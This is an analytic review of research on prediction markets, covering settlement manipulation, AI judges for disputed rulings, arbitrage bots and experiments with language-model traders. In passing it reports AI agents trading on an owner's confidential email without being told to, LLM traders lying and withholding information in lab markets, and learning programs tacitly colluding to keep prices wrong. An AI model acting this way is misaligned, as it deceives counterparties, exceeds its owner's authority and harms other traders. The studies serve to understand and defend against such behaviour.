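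The outcomes don't depend on that definition. Sides priced at 90% or more with ten seconds left lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods, but 34% of the time when a large push went against them. Hedging by market makers is unlikely to explain the difference, because a nearly decided contract leaves them little risk to offset. Late news could still cause both the burst of orders and the upset.

A rule change provides better evidence. Dai and colleagues published their first version in June 2026. In August, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August that average covered 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Traders reacting to news would have had no reason to stop, but the excess order flow in those seconds fell from 30% to 13% and was no longer concentrated in close periods.

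Manipulators' profits also fell. Over the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets met the definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. Over 79 days under the 60-second rule, the same wallets made $8,000 in such periods. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because any group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse later, but that problem doesn't affect the order flow figures.

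The other remedy is a longer contract. Polymarket's fifteen-minute version, which settled in the same way, raised order flow in the final ten seconds by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. In Dai and colleagues' model, a push can decide the outcome only if earlier buying and selling of the asset have nearly cancelled out. Each earlier order comes from an informed trader with probability π and is otherwise random. After an even number n of orders, the chance of an exact balance is

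n! / ((n/2)!)² × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2)

When π = 0.3, this is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 1% after fifty. The manipulator still buys the contract as often as before, but he rarely gets a chance to decide it.

AI makes this kind of manipulation easier to run at scale, because a program can watch all 288 five-minute periods in a day. The suspicious periods were disproportionately at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price. Averaging can't protect contracts that have nothing to average, such as one on whether a speaker will use a particular word.

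### Disputed rulings and AI judges

Someone also has to decide what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the two main ways of doing this. Kalshi's staff check the sources named in each contract, and a committee considers unclear cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA for many contracts. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the proposal stands unless somebody disputes it within a set time, between two hours and two days. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals. When they do, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

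Settling contracts by token-holder vote is safe as long as buying enough votes costs more than the buyer could win. Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In March 2025, the vote settled it as "Yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal. One large token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling had gone against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

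Language models can make such rulings much more cheaply. Kota cites about 90% accuracy for UMA's own system, at half a cent per ruling. A system from Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains, was 99.7% accurate on sports but only 84 to 85% accurate on politics and cryptocurrency.

Kota gave three models the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions and compared their answers with Kalshi's rulings. Answering "No" to every question would have been right 59% of the time. The best single model was right on 82.4% of questions, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right on 83.4%. When the models debated and could revise their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that were confident in wrong answers led others to abandon correct ones.

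If three models were each right 82% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 91% of the time. The actual vote was far less accurate than that because the models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. Some of that correlation may come from the shared search results, since no model can find a fact that the search missed. The models were GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, which are small or old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones would probably score higher.

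Kota proposes letting the models settle only the questions on which all three agree with high confidence, and leaving the rest to people. These questions made up 47% of the total, and the models were right on 97.9% of them. About 12 of the roughly 560 automatic rulings would still be wrong, and a trader who could predict which ones could profit from them.

When an AI model settles a market, the easiest way to predict its ruling is to run the same model. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model rules "Yes" 70% of the time when it happens and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a "Yes" ruling is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 57%. Traders who test the model will set the price near 0.57, which matches the contract's expected payout, but anyone who reads that price as the chance of the event will underestimate it by 23 percentage points. A trader who knows the true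 chance can't profit by correcting the price, because buying at 0.57 only breaks even on average.

Traders who use the same model as the judge without testing it may not notice when it misreads a contract's wording. They will misread it in the same way, so the ruling will seem to confirm their forecast. Under a system like UMA's, they would then have no reason to dispute it. An exchange therefore needs some challengers who use other models or check the facts themselves.

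A trader can also tamper with the evidence. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that a blockchain data service can guarantee which website a piece of data came from, but not that the website is correct. If an AI judge relies on news pages, planting a false report on one of those pages could cost less than buying votes. Requiring several independent sources and a waiting period makes this harder, but also ties up traders' money for longer.

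### Insiders

Insiders usually move prices toward the truth, so at least at first they harm fairness more than accuracy. Suppose an official who knows tomorrow's decision buys "Yes" contracts until the price rises from 30 cents to 90 cents. Anyone watching the price gets an excellent forecast a day early. But the people who sold to her at 30 cents lose 70 cents on each contract, and they could not have learned of the decision from public information. AI agents add a new version of this problem, because an agent that can read its owner's confidential email may trade on it without the owner deciding that it should.

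In Kyle's model, the noise traders whose losses pay the insider never leave, but real traders can. Market makers on Polymarket already pull back when they suspect that the trader on the other side can decide the outcome. Dai and colleagues found that in the last ten seconds of Bitcoin periods that were still close to even, the amount market makers offered near the current price fell by about 64% relative to periods that were already decided. If market makers do the same wherever they expect insiders, those contracts will have fewer standing offers, and a manipulator will need less money to move their prices.

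## Automated arbitrage on Polymarket and Kalshi

Many of the traders who could correct a manipulated price are already programs, and the records of Polymarket and Kalshi are good evidence of which wrong prices they remove. Like the bots on Intrade and Manifold, these programs can detect prices that contradict each other without any information about the event, but correcting prices that are consistent and still wrong requires a better forecast than the market's.

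### Contradictory prices

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and YES contracts cost 50 cents for Adams, 30 cents for Baker and 15 cents for Cole. A program that buys one of each pays 95 cents and collects $1 whoever wins. Its purchases raise the prices until they add up to $1, perhaps at 52, 32 and 16 cents. If Adams's true chance is 65%, her price is still 13 cents too low, but the program stops trading because there is no arbitrage profit left.

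Even the sure profit of 5 cents may not be worth taking if the election is two years away, since the trader could earn more from a bank account paying 4% a year.

On Polymarket, a trader can get her money back before settlement if the YES prices add up to more than $1. Suppose YES contracts on Adams, Baker and Cole cost $0.55, $0.32 and $0.18, a total of $1.05. NO contracts on all three then cost $1.95. Two of the three must pay $1 each, so Polymarket will exchange the set for $2 immediately. It also exchanges partial sets. NO on Adams and NO on Baker together pay $2 if Cole wins and $1 otherwise, so Polymarket will swap them for $1 in cash and a YES contract on Cole. But it doesn't exchange a full set of YES contracts, which the trader must hold until settlement.

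Gebele and colleagues reconstructed order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026 and found 2,098 episodes in which prices were contradictory in the direction that traders cannot convert, but only 36 in the direction that they can. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no conversion, contradictions were about equally common in both directions. That system differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversion caused the imbalance.

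Of the 624 contradictions whose length Gebele and colleagues examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. The rest lasted a median of 16 seconds without conversion and 8 seconds with it, though the second figure comes from only five episodes. Programs can detect a contradiction within 50 minutes, so the long ones probably lasted because the profit didn't justify the wait.

Kalshi reduces the wait by returning the part of a trader's stake that she is certain to recover. She keeps the rest of the position, but may face limits on selling it.

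### How much arbitrageurs earn

Estimates of arbitrage profits on Polymarket differ by more than a factor of 100, even for the same period. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates $39.6 million for markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million over a longer period, but only $291,424 when they applied their method to the same twelve months.

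| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for buying a set | About an hour | About 10 seconds before a conversion, or 10 minutes for a full set held to settlement |
| YES and NO on the same contract | Included, $10.6 million | Excluded |
| Sets of contracts on rival outcomes | $29.0 million | $1.12 million |
| Unlikely outcomes missing from a full set | Allowed, at an estimated cost | Not allowed |

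The time limit matters because prices move. Suppose a trader buys Adams at 0.50 at noon, Baker at 0.30 twenty minutes later and Cole at 0.15 half an hour after that. The candidates' prices may have added up to 1 throughout, in which case she made her 5 cents by taking the risk that they would move against her. Saguillo and colleagues count this as arbitrage, while Gebele and colleagues don't.

The $10.6 million from single contracts probably involved risk as well. Polymarket displays every offer to buy YES at 0.40 as an offer to sell NO at 0.60, so the two prices should never contradict each other. Gebele and colleagues checked 308 million messages from the exchange over a week and found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to the data feed. A trader can still buy both sides for less than a dollar by posting offers to buy YES at 0.48 and NO at 0.50 and waiting for others to accept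 them. This is ordinary market making, and she loses money if the price moves against her after only one offer is taken.

The larger figure is therefore better read as the income of fast and careful traders than as riskless profit. The smaller one leaves out some genuine arbitrage, such as a set that someone assembled over 15 minutes. It also excludes 75 conversions in which three addresses appeared to earn $381,748 in seven minutes. Gebele and colleagues removed these conversions because they looked more like coordinated transfers than competitive trading.

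Competition seems to have made conversions less profitable. The median profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Conversions accounted for 97% of the $1.12 million, and the ten most profitable addresses made about three quarters of the conversion profits.

Little arbitrage was left in Polymarket's basketball markets by early 2026. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 games and found only seven usable price contradictions within individual markets, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds. But the program collecting the data checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it would have missed most shorter episodes and could not time the others accurately. Because Polymarket's order books are mirrored, some of the seven may also have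 been data errors.

Contradictions between related markets were more common. A contract on a team winning by at least two points can't be worth more than a contract on the same team winning at all, yet Cheng and colleagues found 290 episodes in which the first contract cost more. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of 1%. In 77% of them, less than $100 could be traded at the best prices. A trader who took every opportunity of both types, putting at most $100 into each, would have made about $770 in the month.

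Finding related markets is harder outside sports because it requires reading the contracts. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. A further automatic check left 374 pairs that seemed to be linked in the way arbitrage requires, but a manual review confirmed only 13. The model often confused different contests, such as the popular vote and the electoral college. Traders had made only about $95,000 from the 13 pairs. The model was a small one from early 2025, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, so AI could plausibly extend this kind of arbitrage.

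### Errors that arbitrage leaves behind

Gamblers have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it to settlement:

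| How the average is taken | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| By dollars spent | −19.3% (−47.0 to 8.3) | +0.8% (0.6 to 1.1) |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.3% (0.2 to 0.3) |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% (1.3 to 6.9) | +0.4% (0.3 to 0.4) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Longshots do worse in events with many contracts, such as a presidential election, which can have dozens (one for each candidate). They also do worse in the events that attract the most longshot money. Counting every event equally removes most of the weight of these events, and the average return becomes positive. The bias therefore holds for the typical contract but isn't a general rule about unlikely events.

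The pattern is clearest in politics, where longshots lost 16% when contracts were weighted equally and 46% when they were weighted by dollars spent. In sports, longshots made money on both measures, but neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

These errors are tiny when measured in percentage points. The pooled figures imply that longshot buyers paid an average of about 1.2 cents for contracts that won about 1% of the time. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) sorted trades into ten price ranges and found that the average payout in each was within one cent of the average price. Someone who reads a 2-cent contract as a 2% chance will seldom be far wrong in absolute terms, but may overestimate the chance of a rare disaster by half.

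Some of this apparent error comes from the cost of waiting, which pulls long-dated prices toward 0.50. Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the resulting discount on near-certain contracts. They selected contracts in which one side had stayed at 0.90 or above for a week and had not collapsed later. They then used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate what traders pay for a near-certain dollar. Near-certain contracts usually look more underpriced the further they are from settlement, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that pattern.

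The method probably overstates the discount because it leaves out contracts that later collapsed, which makes the others look safer than they were at the time. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt about the outcome raises their estimate. Waiting costs can't easily explain the whole longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses were no smaller in events where traders can share collateral between rival outcomes and so tie up less cash. The losses also appeared among experienced traders and in markets without fees. This bias seems to have persisted despite the tools that help programs remove contradictions.

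A plainer failure occurred in Kalshi's 2024 markets on races for the House of Representatives. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with poll-based forecasts using the Brier score, where lower is better. In 24 House races, Kalshi scored 0.241 and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. A trader who followed the site's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. Kalshi did better in the presidential race, scoring 0.185 while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That comparison depends on a single result, because it mostly reflects Kalshi giving Donald Trump a 57% chance when the models gave him about 50%. Kalshi also did better in all seven battleground states.

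Those forecasts were published, and a simple program could have compared them with Kalshi's prices every day. However, the contracts had been open for only six days and had drawn $236,000 in total, less than $10,000 each. All 24 races were also decided on one night, when polls can err in the same direction everywhere, so the site may have been lucky. Still, this is what one would expect if automated traders focus on the contracts with the most money in them. A market can price its main contracts very well and its thinly traded ones poorly.

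### Who does the trading

A very small group of traders accounts for most of the volume. Crane and Strumpf obtained records of every trader in Kalshi's election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024:

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return on volume traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
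| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The most active 0.2% of traders probably set the price most of the time. They earned 1.5% on volume, but their return on capital may have been much higher because they used the same money repeatedly. Part of that return may have been luck, since 64% of their volume in the main presidential contracts was on Trump, who won. Among people with more than 100 trades, the direction of trading was unrelated to the politics of their home areas, which suggests that they were trading for profit.

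Polymarket is similarly concentrated. Qin and Yang found that 1% of the addresses posting standing offers supplied 84.1% of the volume traded against such offers. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) reports that 68.7% of 1.54 million accounts had lost money in 2026 by mid-October, while the top 1% had made 89.2% of all gains. One person can own several accounts, so control may be even more concentrated.

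This concentration can make a market easier to manipulate. A price that seems to reflect thousands of traders may depend on a few dozen firms that keep offers in the order book. If those firms withdraw when events are confusing, or all rely on the same faulty data, the remaining traders have little money to correct the price.

Heavy trading is good evidence of automation but poor evidence of AI. A trader in Kalshi's top group made more than 150 trades a day, and Crane and Strumpf reasonably infer that such traders were watching the market continuously or using an algorithm. That algorithm could be a few lines of code that post offers one cent above and below the last price, while a language model that researches one question a day would look like an ordinary customer. Trade counts can also overstate activity, because a single $100 order on Polymarket that matches two standing offers appears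 as two trades.

Simple rules can beat a language model. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 and let programs trade against the recorded prices. A rule that bought after unusual falls and sold after unusual rises gained 1.67%. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model, lost 2.77%, and a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The test shows that a bot can profit without understanding the question, but not that the rule would keep working, because almost all of the rule's profit came from a single Bitcoin event.

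### AI traders with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) provides the best direct evidence on AI traders in these markets. Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its positions, could search the web and take notes, and then decided what to buy or sell. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

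All six models lost money on Kalshi, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for the final month, they lost an average of 1.1%. Models that did more research did no better.

Trading costs may explain much of the Kalshi result. Arora and Malpani give Kalshi's fee for accepting an existing offer as 7% of the price multiplied by one minus the price, which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. At that price, a trader who forecasts only as well as the market can expect to lose 3.4% of her outlay. If she puts her whole account through such trades six times, she can expect to lose almost a fifth of it. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test bought by accepting existing offers, and they could trade dozens of times a day. Polymarket was still introducing fees category by category, and most subjects outside sports and cryptocurrency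 had none until March. The models could also search all of Polymarket for opportunities, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of contracts.

The losses therefore don't show that the models forecast worse than the market, but they do show that the models weren't profitably correcting its prices. If anything, they acted as noise traders. One response is to use the model only for forecasting and ordinary code for the rest. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that does this.

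The program, Raven-Agent, trades through a live Polymarket account. Its language model estimates the probability. Fixed rules that the model can't override determine the trades, their size and the risk limits.

Models have also improved since those tests. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents staked money on disguised financial data. Eight agents running Claude Opus 5.5 earned 10.1% on average, and eight running Claude Fable 5.1 earned 7.3%. This was not an event market, and no agent had to find someone willing to trade at a good price. A Fable 5.1 agent used $20.75 of computing at list prices, so at a 7.3% return it needed a stake of about $284 to cover that cost. An Opus 5.5 agent used $2.12 of computing and needed a stake of about $21. Many of the opportunities in the basketball markets were too small to cover the cost of either model.

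Much larger groups of AI traders already operate in cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) followed 3,505 accounts that traded real money in speculative tokens for 21 days, and then several hundred agents that traded futures without an expiry date. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first 24 hours, but almost half of those still closed at a loss. A mechanical rule for when to sell would have improved the result by 0.39% of each position. Different frontier models given the same 416 trading situations showed no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. Knowing when to sell matters less for event contracts because they have a fixed settlement, but a better model may also gain little there if the rules around it are poor.

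Copying successful traders does not easily replace forecasting. Jia and Sun built a program that watched profitable Polymarket accounts and bought the same contracts. In October 2026 it made 20 purchases of about $1 each and lost $3.04. It paid more than the original trader in 13 of the 20 cases, and its purchases were confirmed after a median delay of 112 seconds. Twenty small bets are weak evidence about long-run profits, but higher prices would be expected if the original trader had already taken the cheapest offers.

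None of these studies measures how much of the volume on Polymarket or Kalshi comes from language models. Public trading records show prices, times and account numbers, but not how the account owners made their decisions. Brokers that let customers connect AI agents, as Robinhood does, could label the agents' orders, and researchers could then check whether the agents trade against a distorted price or follow it.

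## Experimental markets with AI traders

In an experimental market, the researcher gives the traders their information and can calculate the correct price in advance, which nobody can do on Polymarket or Kalshi. Galanis ran 1,772 such markets in January 2026, each with three language models as the traders.

### Combining private information

Each market had three facts, such as whether a company's sales would exceed one million in countries A, B and C. Each fact had an independent 50% chance of being true, and a contract on the company's profits paid 1 or 0 depending on which facts were true. Each trader privately learned whether one or two of the facts were true. All three traders knew the payout rule and which facts the others had learned about, but not what the others had learned. They then took turns trading with an LMSR market maker with b = 100, as in the earlier examples.

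Each trader had £1,000 and one, two or three turns. The prompt listed how far purchases of various sizes would move the price, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the failures. The three facts together always determined the payout, and all four contracts were separable, so under Ostrovsky's theorem fully rational traders would bring the price to 1 or 0.

In the easy version, the contract pays if at least two of the facts A, B and C are true, and all three are. The first trader knows only that A is true. The contract then pays unless B and C are both false, which has a 25% chance, so this trader should buy until the price is 0.75. If A had been false, the right price would have been 0.25, so the second trader can infer from the price that A is true. The second trader already knows that B is true, so it can conclude that the contract will pay and should buy until the price is almost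 1, which leaves the third trader with nothing to add.

The hardest version is based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which each person can see everyone's face except her own. The first trader knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. The contract pays if exactly two facts are true. All three are true, so it is worthless, and the traders can work this out as follows:

1. The first trader knows that B and C are true. The contract pays only if A is false, so the right price is 0.50. It would also be 0.50 if just one of B and C were true, but 0 if both were false. A price of 0.50 therefore tells the others that B and C are not both false.
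2. The second trader knows that A and C are true. The contract pays only if B is false, so the price should stay at 0.50. Had C been false, this trader would have concluded that B was true. It would then have known the payout and moved the price to 1 or 0. An unchanged price therefore means that C is true.
3. The third trader knows that A and B are true and can now infer that C is true as well. It should sell until the price is almost 0.

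The final step depends on noticing that the second trader didn't move the price and understanding why. The models rarely managed this:

| Version | Right price after each of the first three turns | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: at least two facts must be true, and all are | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium: all three must be true, but C is false | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
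| Hard: all three must be true, and they are | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard: exactly two must be true, but all are | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

When Galanis asked the models about the dirty-faces puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but nothing in their explanations of their trades suggests that any of them recognised it in the market. People also struggle with this kind of problem. In the laboratory studies Galanis cites, most participants manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

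Some markets did much worse than the medians suggest. Across all four versions, the mean squared error of the final price was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored. The typical market did much better than that, but a minority ended near 1 when the contract was worthless or near 0 when it paid. If every market had reached the right price, the market maker's subsidy would have given each trader an average profit of £25. Instead, traders lost an average of £46.

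### What changed the results

Galanis started the price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to test whether a misleading opening price would do lasting harm. The opening price had no detectable effect on the average error, but the experiment had little power to detect one. In the hardest version, the worst markets had larger errors when the opening price was closer to the truth. This surprising result may be chance, since Galanis tested many combinations. A misleading opening price is also a weak form of manipulation, because nobody spends money to defend it once trading starts.

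Letting the traders post public messages didn't make prices more accurate, and this test could have detected a fairly small effect. The models were guarded in their posts, which averaged 40 words, while the private notes explaining their trades averaged 84. In a later set of markets, Galanis told the models the results of the first set, including that messages had made no difference. They then withheld more information and lied more often, and prices were no more accurate.

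The models were poor at timing when to hide information. A trader has no reason to hide information after its last trade, but the first and second traders were hardly more open on their final turns. Openness rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that everyone knew would last nine rounds. The models seem to have reacted to familiar stopping points rather than planned ahead. Models with this weakness would probably be poor at any manipulation that took several rounds.

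More capable models made fewer disastrous errors, but they didn't improve the median market. Galanis measured ability with a general index, on which teams scored from 7 to 46. A trader's profit was about £14 higher for each extra point on its own score and about £11 lower for each extra point on the market's average score. A strong AI trader therefore has good reason to enter a market full of weak traders, which is a condition of the self-correction argument.

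In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final price came within 0.1 of the truth in 81% of the easy markets, up from 69% in January, and in all of the medium ones, also up from 69%. It did so in 51% of the hard markets, compared with 44% for the four most capable January teams. In the hardest version, the new models were no more likely to find the answer:

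| Final price in the hardest version | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.50 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Within 0.1 of the wrong answer | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anywhere else | 13.4% | 12.6% | 6.9% |

Stronger models stayed near 0.50 where weaker ones had been confidently wrong. An official who reads that price learns nothing, but she isn't misled. A trader that believes 0.50 is right would sell if a manipulator pushed the price to 0.90. It would also buy if a well-informed trader had correctly pushed the price to 0.05, so its caution can keep out information as well as manipulation. Developers have released stronger models since April, which may do better on the hardest version.

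No trader in these markets had an outside stake or more money than the others, and all were instructed to maximise their trading profit. The experiment therefore shows how well AI traders combine information when nobody is trying to stop them. Deck and colleagues gave their human manipulators extra cash and outside pay. Giving an AI trader the same advantages would be a much harder test of the self-correction argument than any Galanis ran.

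### Price bubbles

Settlement limits how long traders can disagree about the value of an event contract. Experiments with assets that never settle show how AI traders behave without that limit. For *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models repeat an experiment first run with people in 2008. Six models at a time act as advisers to pension funds and forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The forecasts themselves determine the price:

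price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If all six advisers always forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98.1, so a badly wrong shared forecast brings the price close to it. Each adviser earns up to 1,300 per period, and pay falls with the square of the forecast error, so each would still earn about 1,204 by forecasting 100.

Knowing the right value can even reduce an adviser's earnings. Suppose five advisers always forecast 80 and the sixth forecasts the right value, 60. The price is then 75.9, so the five earn about 848 each and the sixth earns nothing. To predict the price accurately, the sixth would have to forecast about 79.

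Five of the 15 models produced bubbles. Four of them (o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and a small reasoning model called OLMO-Think) did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs. OLMO-Think typically drove the price to about 950. Three others, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

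Saxena and colleagues attribute the difference to a combination of ability and boldness. The most consistent models worked out that the asset was worth 60 and forecast that. Many of the weakest made simple forecasts that built little momentum. Models of middling ability noticed that price rises were accelerating and forecast that this would continue, which made the price accelerate further. A somewhat more capable trader can therefore make prices less accurate. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, for example, its bubbles disappeared.

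Earlier experiments had suggested that language models would calm markets. Galanis describes a 2025 experiment by Henning and colleagues in which models priced an asset near its fundamental value in a type of market where people regularly create bubbles. The traders in those experiments varied little. Saxena and colleagues also put six different models into one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, but bubbles formed in 52% of the 50 mixed runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

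When Saxena and colleagues placed one of the steadier models, GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend once forecasting 60 was no longer profitable. Gemini predicted what the others would forecast and adjusted its own forecast to match. It earned 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, and the bubbles in its markets rose and burst faster. Gemini also had help from its training data, since it sometimes referred to the price formula, which the instructions didn't include.

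None of these advisers could bet against a bubble, and the self-correction argument relies on traders doing so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about contracts that settle soon. It is more relevant to contracts that settle in several years. If an agent's owner judges it by the current value of its holdings, the agent has a reason to predict other traders' opinions instead of the event.

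*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning programs can keep an asset overpriced indefinitely without communicating. In its model, a market maker and a trader both own some of the asset and learn to maximise the current market value of what they hold, so both gain when the asset's price rises. This mechanism shouldn't carry over to an exchange for event contracts, because every Yes contract there has a matching No. When the Yes price rises, holders of No lose exactly what holders of Yes gain.

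### How trading programs learn to hold back

AI traders can also leave a price wrong by trading too little on what they know. In Kyle's model, each informed trader's orders move the price against all the others. Two informed traders would earn more in total if both traded less, though either could then gain by trading more. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate the effect for a simple version of the model in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. When noise trading is as large as the typical gap between the asset's value and the starting price, two competing traders each order 0.71 units per unit of that gap. In a cartel, they each order 0.53 units and earn one eighth more.

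These figures imply that a cartel makes prices considerably less accurate. If the market maker keeps the pricing rule suited to competition, the price moves on average two thirds of the way to the true value when the traders compete, but only half of the way when they form a cartel. A contract that starts at 0.50 and should be at 0.80 would then reach an average price of 0.70 under competition and 0.65 under a cartel. The mean squared pricing error after trading is 33% of its starting level under competition and 47% under a cartel.

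Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would learn on their own to hold back. The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every order size in every situation. It usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one, then uses the result to update that order's estimate. The random trials become rarer over time. In each period, the programs trade a new asset. They receive its value and the previous asset's price and value, but they can't communicate and have no information about who else is trading.

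They nevertheless learned to under-react to their information and earned more than competition would allow. In markets with little noise, they did so through a threat of punishment. If the last price moved only moderately in response to the asset's value, each program traded cautiously. If it moved strongly, which suggested that someone had traded hard, they all traded hard and everyone's profits fell. Nobody programmed this threat. The programs learned that caution was more profitable after a moderate price move and aggression after a strong one. The threat also works only if many investors trade on price alone. Without them, informed traders must hide what they know so carefully that the price doesn't reveal whether one of them traded hard.

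In noisier markets, the programs under-reacted because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8, but luck affects the large order's result much more. If early bad luck lowers the program's estimate for the large order to 7, it switches to the small one and seldom tries the large one again, so the estimate stays at 7. If early good luck raises the estimate to 13, the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate drifts back to 10. Only the underestimates last, so the programs place large orders too rarely. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

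In both cases, prices became less informative and mispricing grew. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues add that less noise strengthens collusion based on threats but weakens collusion based on biased learning. This weakens Hanson and Oprea's argument that the noise a manipulator adds rewards informed traders. If those traders are programs with this learning bias, the extra noise also makes them trade less aggressively than they would under competition, so they may miss part of the reward.

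### Does learned collusion depend on the algorithm?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The label doesn't change how wrong the price is, but the remedy depends on what caused the error. A regulator might break up a cartel that punishes members who compete, whereas fixing a biased learning rule requires better code.

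*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows how much depends on the programs' code. Two programs repeatedly choose a high or a low price, and each sees only its own payoffs. For example, each might earn 0.6 if both choose high and 0.3 if both choose low. If one undercuts the other, it might earn 1 and the other nothing. If the programs are identical and never act randomly, they always make the same choice, so each learns that high earns more than low, and both settle on high. If each instead chose high or low at random with equal probability, high would earn an average of 0.30 and low would earn 0.65, so both would learn to undercut.

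Douglas and colleagues prove that identical deterministic programs always end up colluding in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that never stop experimenting at random don't collude in the long run, but programs that gradually stop experimenting sometimes do. High joint profits can therefore arise without any threat, and a small change in the learning rule can remove them. The game has no information to trade on, so these results don't show how often collusion would occur in an event market.

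Tran and Yu tested directly for the threat of punishment by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to compete harder for one period, and checking whether its rival responded. The Q-learning programs in their market had gone 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but the rival never reacted. The trader forced to compete harder gained the equivalent of 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. When Tran and Yu changed the learning rule so that programs also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed, the under-reaction disappeared. This supports Dou and colleagues' account of biased learning, but the experiment doesn't fully test their punishment account because the market lacks the investors who trade on price alone.

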